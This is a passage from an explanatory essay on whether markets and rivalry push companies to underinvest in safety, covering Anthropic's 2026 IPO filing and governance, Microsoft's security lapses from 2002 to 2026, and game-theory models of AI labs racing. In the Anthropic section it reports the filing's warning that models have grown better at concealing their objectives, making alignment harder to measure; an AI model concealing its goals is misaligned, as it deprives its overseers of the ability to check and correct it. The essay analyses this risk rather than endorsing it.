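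It is harder to establish whether Anthropic spends too little on safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported for Reuters that the company did not disclose its spending on safety research in a September draft of its prospectus and said the returns were unclear. Anthropic had separately said that safety accounted for about 6 percent of its research computing in one sample week. Anyone calling that share short-termist would have to show that a larger one would have made the company more valuable in the long run, and nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to show that.

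### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic is a useful test of how much the stock market matters. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded it in 2021 and designed its ownership to resist pressure from shareholders. It published its S-1, the registration statement for a public share offering, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic's S-1 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The page count doesn't measure how worried Anthropic is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves. Investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of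 risks.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its own precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. More than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Such a company depends on frequent releases, and the September draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them as inherent to staying at the frontier. These passages fit the explanation based on rivals better than the one based on impatient shareholders. If Anthropic had no competitors, most customers would presumably keep paying for the old model while they waited for the new one.

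Anthropic also warned that, because its models now contribute to its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The models do some of the safety research as well, and they have become better at concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it might discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain a model at great expense. Software vendors also ship first and fix later, but retraining a model costs far more than distributing a patch.

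Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. He also read the filing as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry took part. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but omits much of the harm it could do to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it means the filing cannot be used to measure the size of the externality.

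#### Who can make Anthropic hurry

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives directors legal protection to put safety ahead of profit, but does not require them to in any particular case. Under Delaware law, shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce the balancing, but the public cannot.

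Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, picks most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share that outvotes everyone else on most other questions, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to use it. The table combines details from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) and The Tech Portal.

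| Who | Power | Stake in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on other shareholder matters, including the remaining directors | About 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price |
| Holders of ordinary (Class A) shares | 49.9 percent of the vote on those matters | Rises and falls with their shares |

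Impatient shareholders cannot replace Anthropic's managers for moving too slowly. This protection should outlast the founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left, so taking over the board will be slow.

But Stein's managers cut unseen work because they care about the share price, whether or not shareholders can dismiss them. Anthropic's founders have a great deal of money in its shares, although they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The company also pays employees partly in shares and may want to raise more capital, and a lower share price makes both harder. Of the people in the table, only the trustees have nothing to gain from a good quarter. They act through the directors they choose. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that these directors have been a majority of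 the board only since April 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In the September draft, Anthropic said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If some safety decisions would cost shareholders money even in the long term, a longer horizon alone will not lead a company to make them. Anthropic also expressed confidence in the draft that the market would reward reliable and secure AI. Both can be true, because only some safety work attracts customers, and an ordinary company, even a patient one, can be relied on to do only that work.

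#### What the listing can tell us

Anthropic's behaviour before the listing was mixed. In April 2026, while reportedly preparing to float, it withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release because of the risks (Nolan 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Investors valued the company at about $380 billion at the time, and at $965 billion in May (SAN, *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*). Withholding the model evidently did not deter them, though revenue was growing so fast that it could have hidden a considerable loss of value from the decision. In September, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. It delayed some training in November.

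Before Anthropic went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the company's shares because of its public-benefit status. Even if some did, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including private placements, it raised more than $107 billion.

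Nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without the trust or the founders' special share, so we can't conclude that the market rewarded safety. Some investors probably just wanted a stake in a leading AI company, and one research firm expected index funds, which hold whatever is in an index, to buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, as quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 to 45 percent. Investors seemed to be forecasting the distant future from the latest results, as Stein assumed. This doesn't prove short-termism, because slower growth is real evidence about the future, and worries about an AI bubble were also pulling down other technology shares.

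If Anthropic now cuts testing to keep up its release schedule, shareholders' votes cannot be the reason, and rivals or indifferent customers are more likely explanations. If it slows down when a company less protected from shareholders would not, its structure may be part of the reason. OpenAI, which may go public in 2027, could serve as a comparison, but an imperfect one, because Anthropic's founders already cared about safety before they designed the structure.

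Researcher departures offer an earlier test, because Bernstein found that inventors left after their firms went public. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares until as late as mid-May 2027, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of theirs from the first day. If going public affects safety research as it affected patents, experienced researchers should start to leave as the restrictions on selling end, whatever the board decides about the next release.

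## One company over two decades: Microsoft

Anthropic became a listed company only recently, whereas Microsoft has been one since 1986. Since then, Microsoft has neglected security, reformed, and then let security slip again. It dominated one market and later chased the leader in another. Its history therefore allows comparisons between periods and market positions that a single incident does not, although it covers only one company.

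### The worms and the memo

The "I Love You" worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread by email in 2000. The Code Red and Nimda worms attacked Microsoft's web server software the following year. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* presents these attacks as the reason for an email that Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent to every employee on 15 January 2002.

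The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduced Gates's email in full. Gates wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features, but that these features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". He told employees that, from then on, they should choose security when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem.

Some of Gates's engineers already knew how to do this. Michael Howard had co-written a book on secure programming. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), he recalls explaining security flaws to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a copy of the book. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it.

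Outsiders were sceptical. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top executive. The Register's writer mocked Gates for citing a change to the Outlook email program as a good example. He wrote that Microsoft had put up with years of public humiliation before it stopped Outlook from launching malicious programs automatically.

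Gates's stated reasons were mostly commercial. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a platform for software that works over the internet, and he warned that people would not use it unless they trusted it. Some corporations were already slow to do business online because they thought existing systems weren't good enough. He added that a flaw in one product could damage customers' view of the whole company.

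Microsoft's dominance probably made this last worry more pressing. Customers who depended on Windows would find it hard to leave, but nobody had to adopt .NET, so a bad reputation could reduce .NET sales even if Windows kept selling. Complaints alone had not been enough to get Microsoft to act. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), IDC analyst Dan Kusnetzky said that users had been "loudly complaining" for quite some time and that he was surprised Microsoft was only now listening.

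### Stopping work on Windows

Microsoft then gave up product development time to train its programmers in security. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002. The interruption lasted longer than planned, and IT World Canada's *Gates celebrates Trustworthy Computing in e-mail* reported that thousands of engineers stopped development for ten weeks. If all 7,000 did so, Microsoft lost about 1,350 engineer-years of product work. Windows Server 2003, its next server operating system, "all but ground to a halt" during the training, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003).

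A company can't stop work every time it wants to improve security, so in July 2004 Microsoft turned the exercise into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Two of its designers, Lipner and Howard, described the steps in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005).

| Stage | Security work |
|---|---|
| Requirements | An adviser from the central security team helps the product team plan security milestones |
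| Design | Engineers work out what each component must protect and how someone might attack it, which they call threat modelling, and limit what the product exposes to outsiders |
| Implementation | Engineers follow coding standards, review one another's code, scan it with automatic tools and feed it malformed input |
| Verification | The product team reviews and tests the nearly finished product again, including old code |
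| Release | The central security team carries out its own review, two to six months before the product is complete |
| Support | Engineers trace the causes of newly reported flaws and look for similar ones |

Microsoft was making these steps mandatory for software that handled personal information, connected to a network or served organisations. Games for very young children were exempt. The security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step because it prevented flaws instead of finding them later. If testers trying to break into a finished product found many flaws, Lipner and Howard wanted the product team to return to the earlier stages, not just fix those flaws.

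People outside the product team carried out the final review before a product's release. This kind of separation protects slow work from the pressure of launch bonuses. But Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It gave top managers a picture of the product's security, so its effect depended on whether they were willing to delay a launch.

The early results were good. Microsoft counted 40 bulletins about "critical" or "important" flaws in Windows 2000 Server during its first 320 days on sale, and nine for Windows Server 2003 during its first 320 days. In two years Microsoft issued only one bulletin about the new version of the web server that the worms had attacked, for a flaw in a component that Windows did not install by default. Bulletins for all Microsoft products fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security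 Win with New Development Rules*.

Microsoft itself counted the flaws and rated their severity. A bulletin can also cover several flaws, and fewer people search for flaws in a product that few customers have installed. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims. Later evidence also suggested improvement. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cites tests by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who fed malformed input to Microsoft's software and found significantly fewer flaws than before.

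Lipner and Howard also thought that the benefits to Microsoft, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs. If so, the company may have passed up profitable work before 2002, which would be short-termism. But the worms had made customers care more about security, so the same work might have lost money in 1995.

### A warning about sign-in

In 2024, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published the account of Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a technology company, Harris began to examine Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that organisations ran on their own servers. It let employees sign in once and then use almost every program they needed, including those in the cloud.

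After someone signed in, the server issued a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Cloud services admitted anyone with a properly signed token. An intruder who broke into the server could copy the key, forge tokens for any user, and read files and email in the cloud while appearing to be a legitimate employee. Forged tokens also bypassed extra checks, such as a code sent by text message.

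Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers, and that turning the feature off could upset the federal government, whose employees would have to sign in twice and could not use their mandatory smart cards for the cloud. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one". Microsoft was hoping to win a multibillion-dollar cloud contract from the Pentagon at the time, and single sign-on was one of its selling points against a rival, Okta.

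In the inequality used at the start, *w* × *b* > *c* + *d*, *c* was small because the warning itself would have cost Microsoft very little. The larger term was *d*, the business that Microsoft feared losing to rivals. The benefit would have gone mainly to customers. When Harris told the New York Police Department about the weakness, the department agreed to turn off the feature despite the inconvenience. That is only one customer, but others could not make the same choice because Microsoft had not told them about the risk.

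Harris left in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Four months later, news emerged that Russian hackers had broken into American agencies and companies. The attack is known as SolarWinds, after the firm whose software updates the hackers had corrupted. They used the weakness to steal data from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on in the product, and began offering the permanent alternative in 2022.

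Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment of the weakness had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Some evidence supports that reply. When the security firm CyberArk mentioned the weakness to a private group of researchers in 2017, most were unimpressed. An intruder also had to break into the customer's own server first, which Microsoft's security team gave as its reason for not acting. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

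Harris has a stake in the story, and his account of what the manager said is hard to check because the manager did not return ProPublica's calls. But three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining about the decision at the time. The argument about the customer's server was also awkward for Microsoft, because the company was promoting the cloud as safer than those servers.

Other former employees said that Gates's memo made product teams more responsive to the security team at first, but that its influence faded. After Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014, he staked the company's future on its cloud business, Azure, which was far behind Amazon's. Nate Warfield, who worked on the security team from 2016, said that Azure employees were promoted for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. Dustin Childs, whose criticism of faulty patches appeared earlier, had also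 worked on the security team, and said it was so short of staff that it learned to look for reasons not to fix things.

### The key from 2016

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's panel for investigating major cyber incidents, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

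The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let them forge tokens. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service for organisations accepted those tokens too, so the hackers could open almost any mailbox on the service worldwide.

Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for organisations, but employees still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021, this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft then stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old, and the 2016 key, which it had planned to retire in March 2021, still worked two years later. The decision is an example of security work losing out because its benefits are invisible, since customers notice an outage within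 minutes but an old key does no harm until someone steals it.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using records of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The department's purchase therefore protected 21 other organisations that had contributed nothing to it. Because of this externality, each customer has too little reason to buy the records. The Board wanted cloud companies to supply them at no extra charge.

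The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that the company had given low priority to security investment and risk management, and had moved away from the priorities in Gates's memo. It suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements.

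The Board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence the file had contained the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. In the meantime, customers who wanted to judge the risk of staying with Microsoft were relying on the uncorrected explanation.

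Other cloud companies had done more. After hackers attacked Google and other firms in 2009, Google rebuilt its sign-in system to record the passes it issued wherever possible, which makes forged ones easy to reject. Amazon and Oracle used designs that made a forged or stolen pass much less useful. The Board learned this largely from the companies, which had an interest in looking better than Microsoft. Still, all three later shared the Pentagon's cloud contract with Microsoft, so they were competing with it for some of the same business while they did this work.

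### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second major reform, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, several months before the Board reported. The company promised to build security into the design, default settings and daily operation of its products. After the report, Nadella told employees to "do security" if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority. Gates had given a similar instruction 22 years earlier.

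This time Microsoft also changed how it judged its staff. It said in May 2024 that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards security goals. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reported in 2025 that every employee had a security priority tied to performance reviews. These changes address Warfield's complaint about promotions, but they can still lead people to focus on whatever the company measures.

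By April 2025, Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to its second security reform, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 engineer-years, or 23 times the estimate for the 2002 interruption. The blogger Paul Thurrott, writing about an earlier progress report in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because the company had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002. The second reform did take far more labour, but Microsoft was also a much larger company by then, and it had given up new features to make room for the first.

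In the latest figures, from Microsoft's own *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives have reached their target, three are nearing completion and twelve have made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives. If that number hasn't changed, ten are in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that sign-in methods designed to resist phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) now protect 99.97 percent of the company's combinations of users and devices. It also says that Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused apps and that more than 99 percent of full-time employees had completed mandatory training.

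These figures measure work done, and some are better evidence of security than others. Completed training shows only that people attended. Phishing-resistant sign-in blocks a common kind of attack, but it would not have stopped the 2023 intruders, who used forged tokens and so didn't have to sign in. Storing keys in dedicated hardware, which the Board recommended, would be more relevant to that attack, and Microsoft has built such hardware into its cloud.

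Some of Microsoft's security work is long-term. The company aims to move its critical products by 2029 to encryption that future quantum computers could not break. No quantum computer can yet break the encryption in use today, but spies can collect encrypted data now and read it later. New Surface computers for businesses also contain firmware (the software closest to the hardware) written in a memory-safe language.

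### A pledge that anyone can sign

In May 2024, a month after the Board's report came out, CISA invited software companies to make a public promise. Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* commit to a good-faith effort towards seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of whole classes
- more customers installing security patches
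- a published policy that allows outsiders to test products and report flaws
- fuller public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers who are investigating an intrusion

Microsoft was among the first 68 companies to sign the CISA pledge. By June 2026 there were 367 signatories, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), and the pledge was still voluntary.

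Companies that sign CISA's pledge promise to publicly show measurable progress within a year. The goals are not legally binding, and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that CISA could do little if a company chose only the goals it liked. Jack Cable, who worked on the pledge at CISA, told The Record that the agency would not remove companies that fell behind. He thought the pledge helped companies make small improvements faster than they otherwise would.

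Outsiders can check whether a company has met some of the goals, such as publishing a policy for reporting flaws or shipping products without a default password. It is much harder to tell whether a company has disclosed every flaw it found, since only the company knows how many there were. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to the companies' own reports and states that a listing is not an endorsement. Careful and careless vendors can therefore both appear on the list, so buyers still face much of the lemons problem.

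### Rivals, managers or buyers

Competition alone cannot explain why Microsoft postponed security work. By the late 1990s it had beaten the Mac and IBM's OS/2 and controlled most of the market for PC operating systems, yet it kept selling software that the worms could exploit. Competition may still have contributed, since Microsoft had rivals in server software and may have feared newcomers. Anderson describes a vendor that ships early and gets security right by version 3, but Microsoft made its largest security effort after the worms had embarrassed it and when it had a new platform to sell.

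Rivalry mattered more in the cloud, where Microsoft was trying to catch Amazon. Harris ties a particular refusal to a contract and a competitor, which is more direct evidence than a general claim about market pressure. But Google, Amazon and Oracle competed in the same market and protected their sign-in systems better, so rivalry did not force every company to make Microsoft's choice.

Rewards for launching features explain Microsoft's drift away from its 2002 reforms better than stock market pressure does, and a privately held company could have offered the same rewards. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former managers, blamed the stock market, saying that listed technology companies are "beholden to the share price". But Microsoft was listed throughout, so that pressure alone cannot explain both the reforms and the later drift. Microsoft also invested in the cloud despite that pressure, though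 the investment took years to pay off.

The explanation based on what buyers can see accounts for more of Microsoft's record. The company acted in 2002 and 2023 after attacks visible to its customers, and it neglected risks they could not see. But buyers who learn about a risk do not necessarily leave. The Pentagon gave Microsoft a share of its cloud contract after the SolarWinds attack, and in 2024 it was seeking to expand its use of the company's products. According to DiCola, one reason product teams wanted so badly to win such customers was that these customers "tend to buy that product forever".

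## How rivalry speeds up AI development

Rivalry does not affect every firm the same way, as Microsoft and its cloud competitors show. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have modeled when AI companies would speed each other up, and by how much. Most of these models assume that the first company to build a very powerful system wins a large prize, and that a catastrophe caused by one company would ruin all of them.

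### Two firms, two games

Suppose two AI firms, A and B, can each either race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 20 and the loser loses 20, unless the winner's system causes a catastrophe, in which case each firm loses 180. These numbers are invented.

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, a firm that races alone has an expected score of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10. The table gives A's expected score first and B's second.

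| Catastrophe 5 percent likely | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| A races | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 10 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −9 instead of −28 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get −9, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm can rely on the other's promise to hold back because each gains by breaking it.

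Now let the chance of catastrophe be 20 percent.

| Catastrophe 20 percent likely | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| A races | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

A firm now loses by racing alone, so it will hold back if it expects its rival to do so. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because racing yields −36 and holding back yields −52. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. It has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms hold back in one and race in the other.

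*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

In the tables, *D* is nine times *W*, so the crossover is at 10 percent. The crossover would be at 1 percent if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 percent if the two were equal.

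According to the essay, an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible given the views several AI executives have stated publicly, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. That conclusion depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If winning would double its value, the loss from catastrophe (*D*) equals the gain from winning (*W*) for shareholders, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the probability of catastrophe reaches 50 percent. Executives who expect to die in the catastrophe will put *D* much higher. But a reader of the essay pointed out that some may also put *W* very high, because they hope advanced AI will save them from dying of old age.

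The penalty for losing the race does not appear in the formula. The essay emphasizes this because people often justify racing by how bad it would be if the other side won. But the penalty does affect how much the firms must trust each other. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a penalty of 20, holding back is A's better choice only if A is more than 44 percent sure that B will hold back too. If the penalty were 60, A would have to be 62 percent sure. If the penalty stayed at 20 but the chance of catastrophe were 11 percent, just past the crossover, A would have to be 90 percent sure. Two firms in a stag hunt can therefore still race because neither has good enough evidence that the other will hold back.

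### Trading safety for speed

Companies can also choose options between racing and stopping, such as cutting a week or a month of testing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model in which each team picks any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

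Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. With μ equal to 1, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins. Each of *n* teams with enmity *e* goes on cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at a safety level of

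*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

Disaster is more likely when more teams compete, because each has less chance of winning and so less reason to care how safe its own system would be. It is less likely when the teams are less hostile to each other. It is also less likely when their capabilities vary more widely, because skill then decides more races and a team gains less by cutting back on precautions.

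In this model, every increase in safety lowers performance by the same amount, so the conflict between safety and winning is an assumption. The model does not cover work that makes a system both safer and more attractive to customers, which companies would need no persuading to do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm must divide its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

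They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. In the second table above, both firms likewise expect to lose by racing but would lose more by letting the other race alone. This could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and build the technology anyway, but so could vanity or a belief that their own company is the careful one.

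Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below a critical level. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, more resources may make the outcome safer, because firms can invest in both speed and safety. In that case, limiting computing power could make the outcome less safe.

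### How much faster a race goes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In its main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of development, and a common rule would lengthen that to 69 months.

From the time a model can automate machine-learning engineering until one surpasses human scientists in every field, each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. When labs race, they put 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

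The *hazard* is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11 percent chance of disaster. In Gan's model it is

λ = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e⁻ˢ.

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of a given capability, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also exposes people to dangerous models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge is larger than the harm from the longer exposure.

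A lab will accept another month of delay if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. Under a common rule, the three labs lose only the interest on a prize that arrives a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent, so they accept any month that cuts the hazard by at least that much. A lab that is racing demands a cut of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly interest. The share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, π, is one half. The remaining term, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so that a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

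With three labs, the formula gives about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times what the common rule requires. Interest accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because a catastrophe would wipe out all three labs but each counts only its own loss. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A lab wins business from the others by arriving a month before them, but no lab's odds would change if all three arrived a month earlier.

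Labs that race run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 5.8 percent under the common rule, which leaves safety research at 5 percent of computing power. If the rule also raised safety research to 25 percent, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Without a common rule, the same increase lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, because safer labs respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research. Voluntary safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, leave that incentive in place.

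#### The contest or the externality

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 5.8 percent depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he first removes the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the harm its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 5.8 percent, which closes 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

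The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every advantage of speed, including its chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Labs would spend only 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research with the externality alone, and only 3.1 percent with the contest alone.

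These numbers come from a scenario, and nobody has measured most of the quantities behind them. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the 18 months and the 75 percent by judgement for a worked example. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, then set κ at the value that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast despite so much danger, but it is not evidence that the contest is strong.

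Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75 percent risk at full speed | 25 percent risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Cut in hazard a racing lab demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share without the externality | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
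| Contest's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the milder case the common rule prevents much less, and on average the externality matters more than the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for exactly the same event. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, interest and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed research share even without a contest. So if AI is only moderately dangerous, less of the blame belongs to the race for the prize and more to the fact that most of the damage would fall on others.

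The common rule in the main scenario would also nearly halt capability research. Labs would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into it and would still finish in under six years, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. Investors probably would not pay for such growth in an industry that had almost stopped improving its product. Under a milder rule, which delays the finish by at most 12 months, labs would put 7.7 percent into capability research and finish in 30 months, with a 47 percent risk remaining.

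### One lab slows down, or all of them publish

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the 0.06 percent limit, the other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lab that limits itself to 10 percent gets a similar fraction of the benefit.

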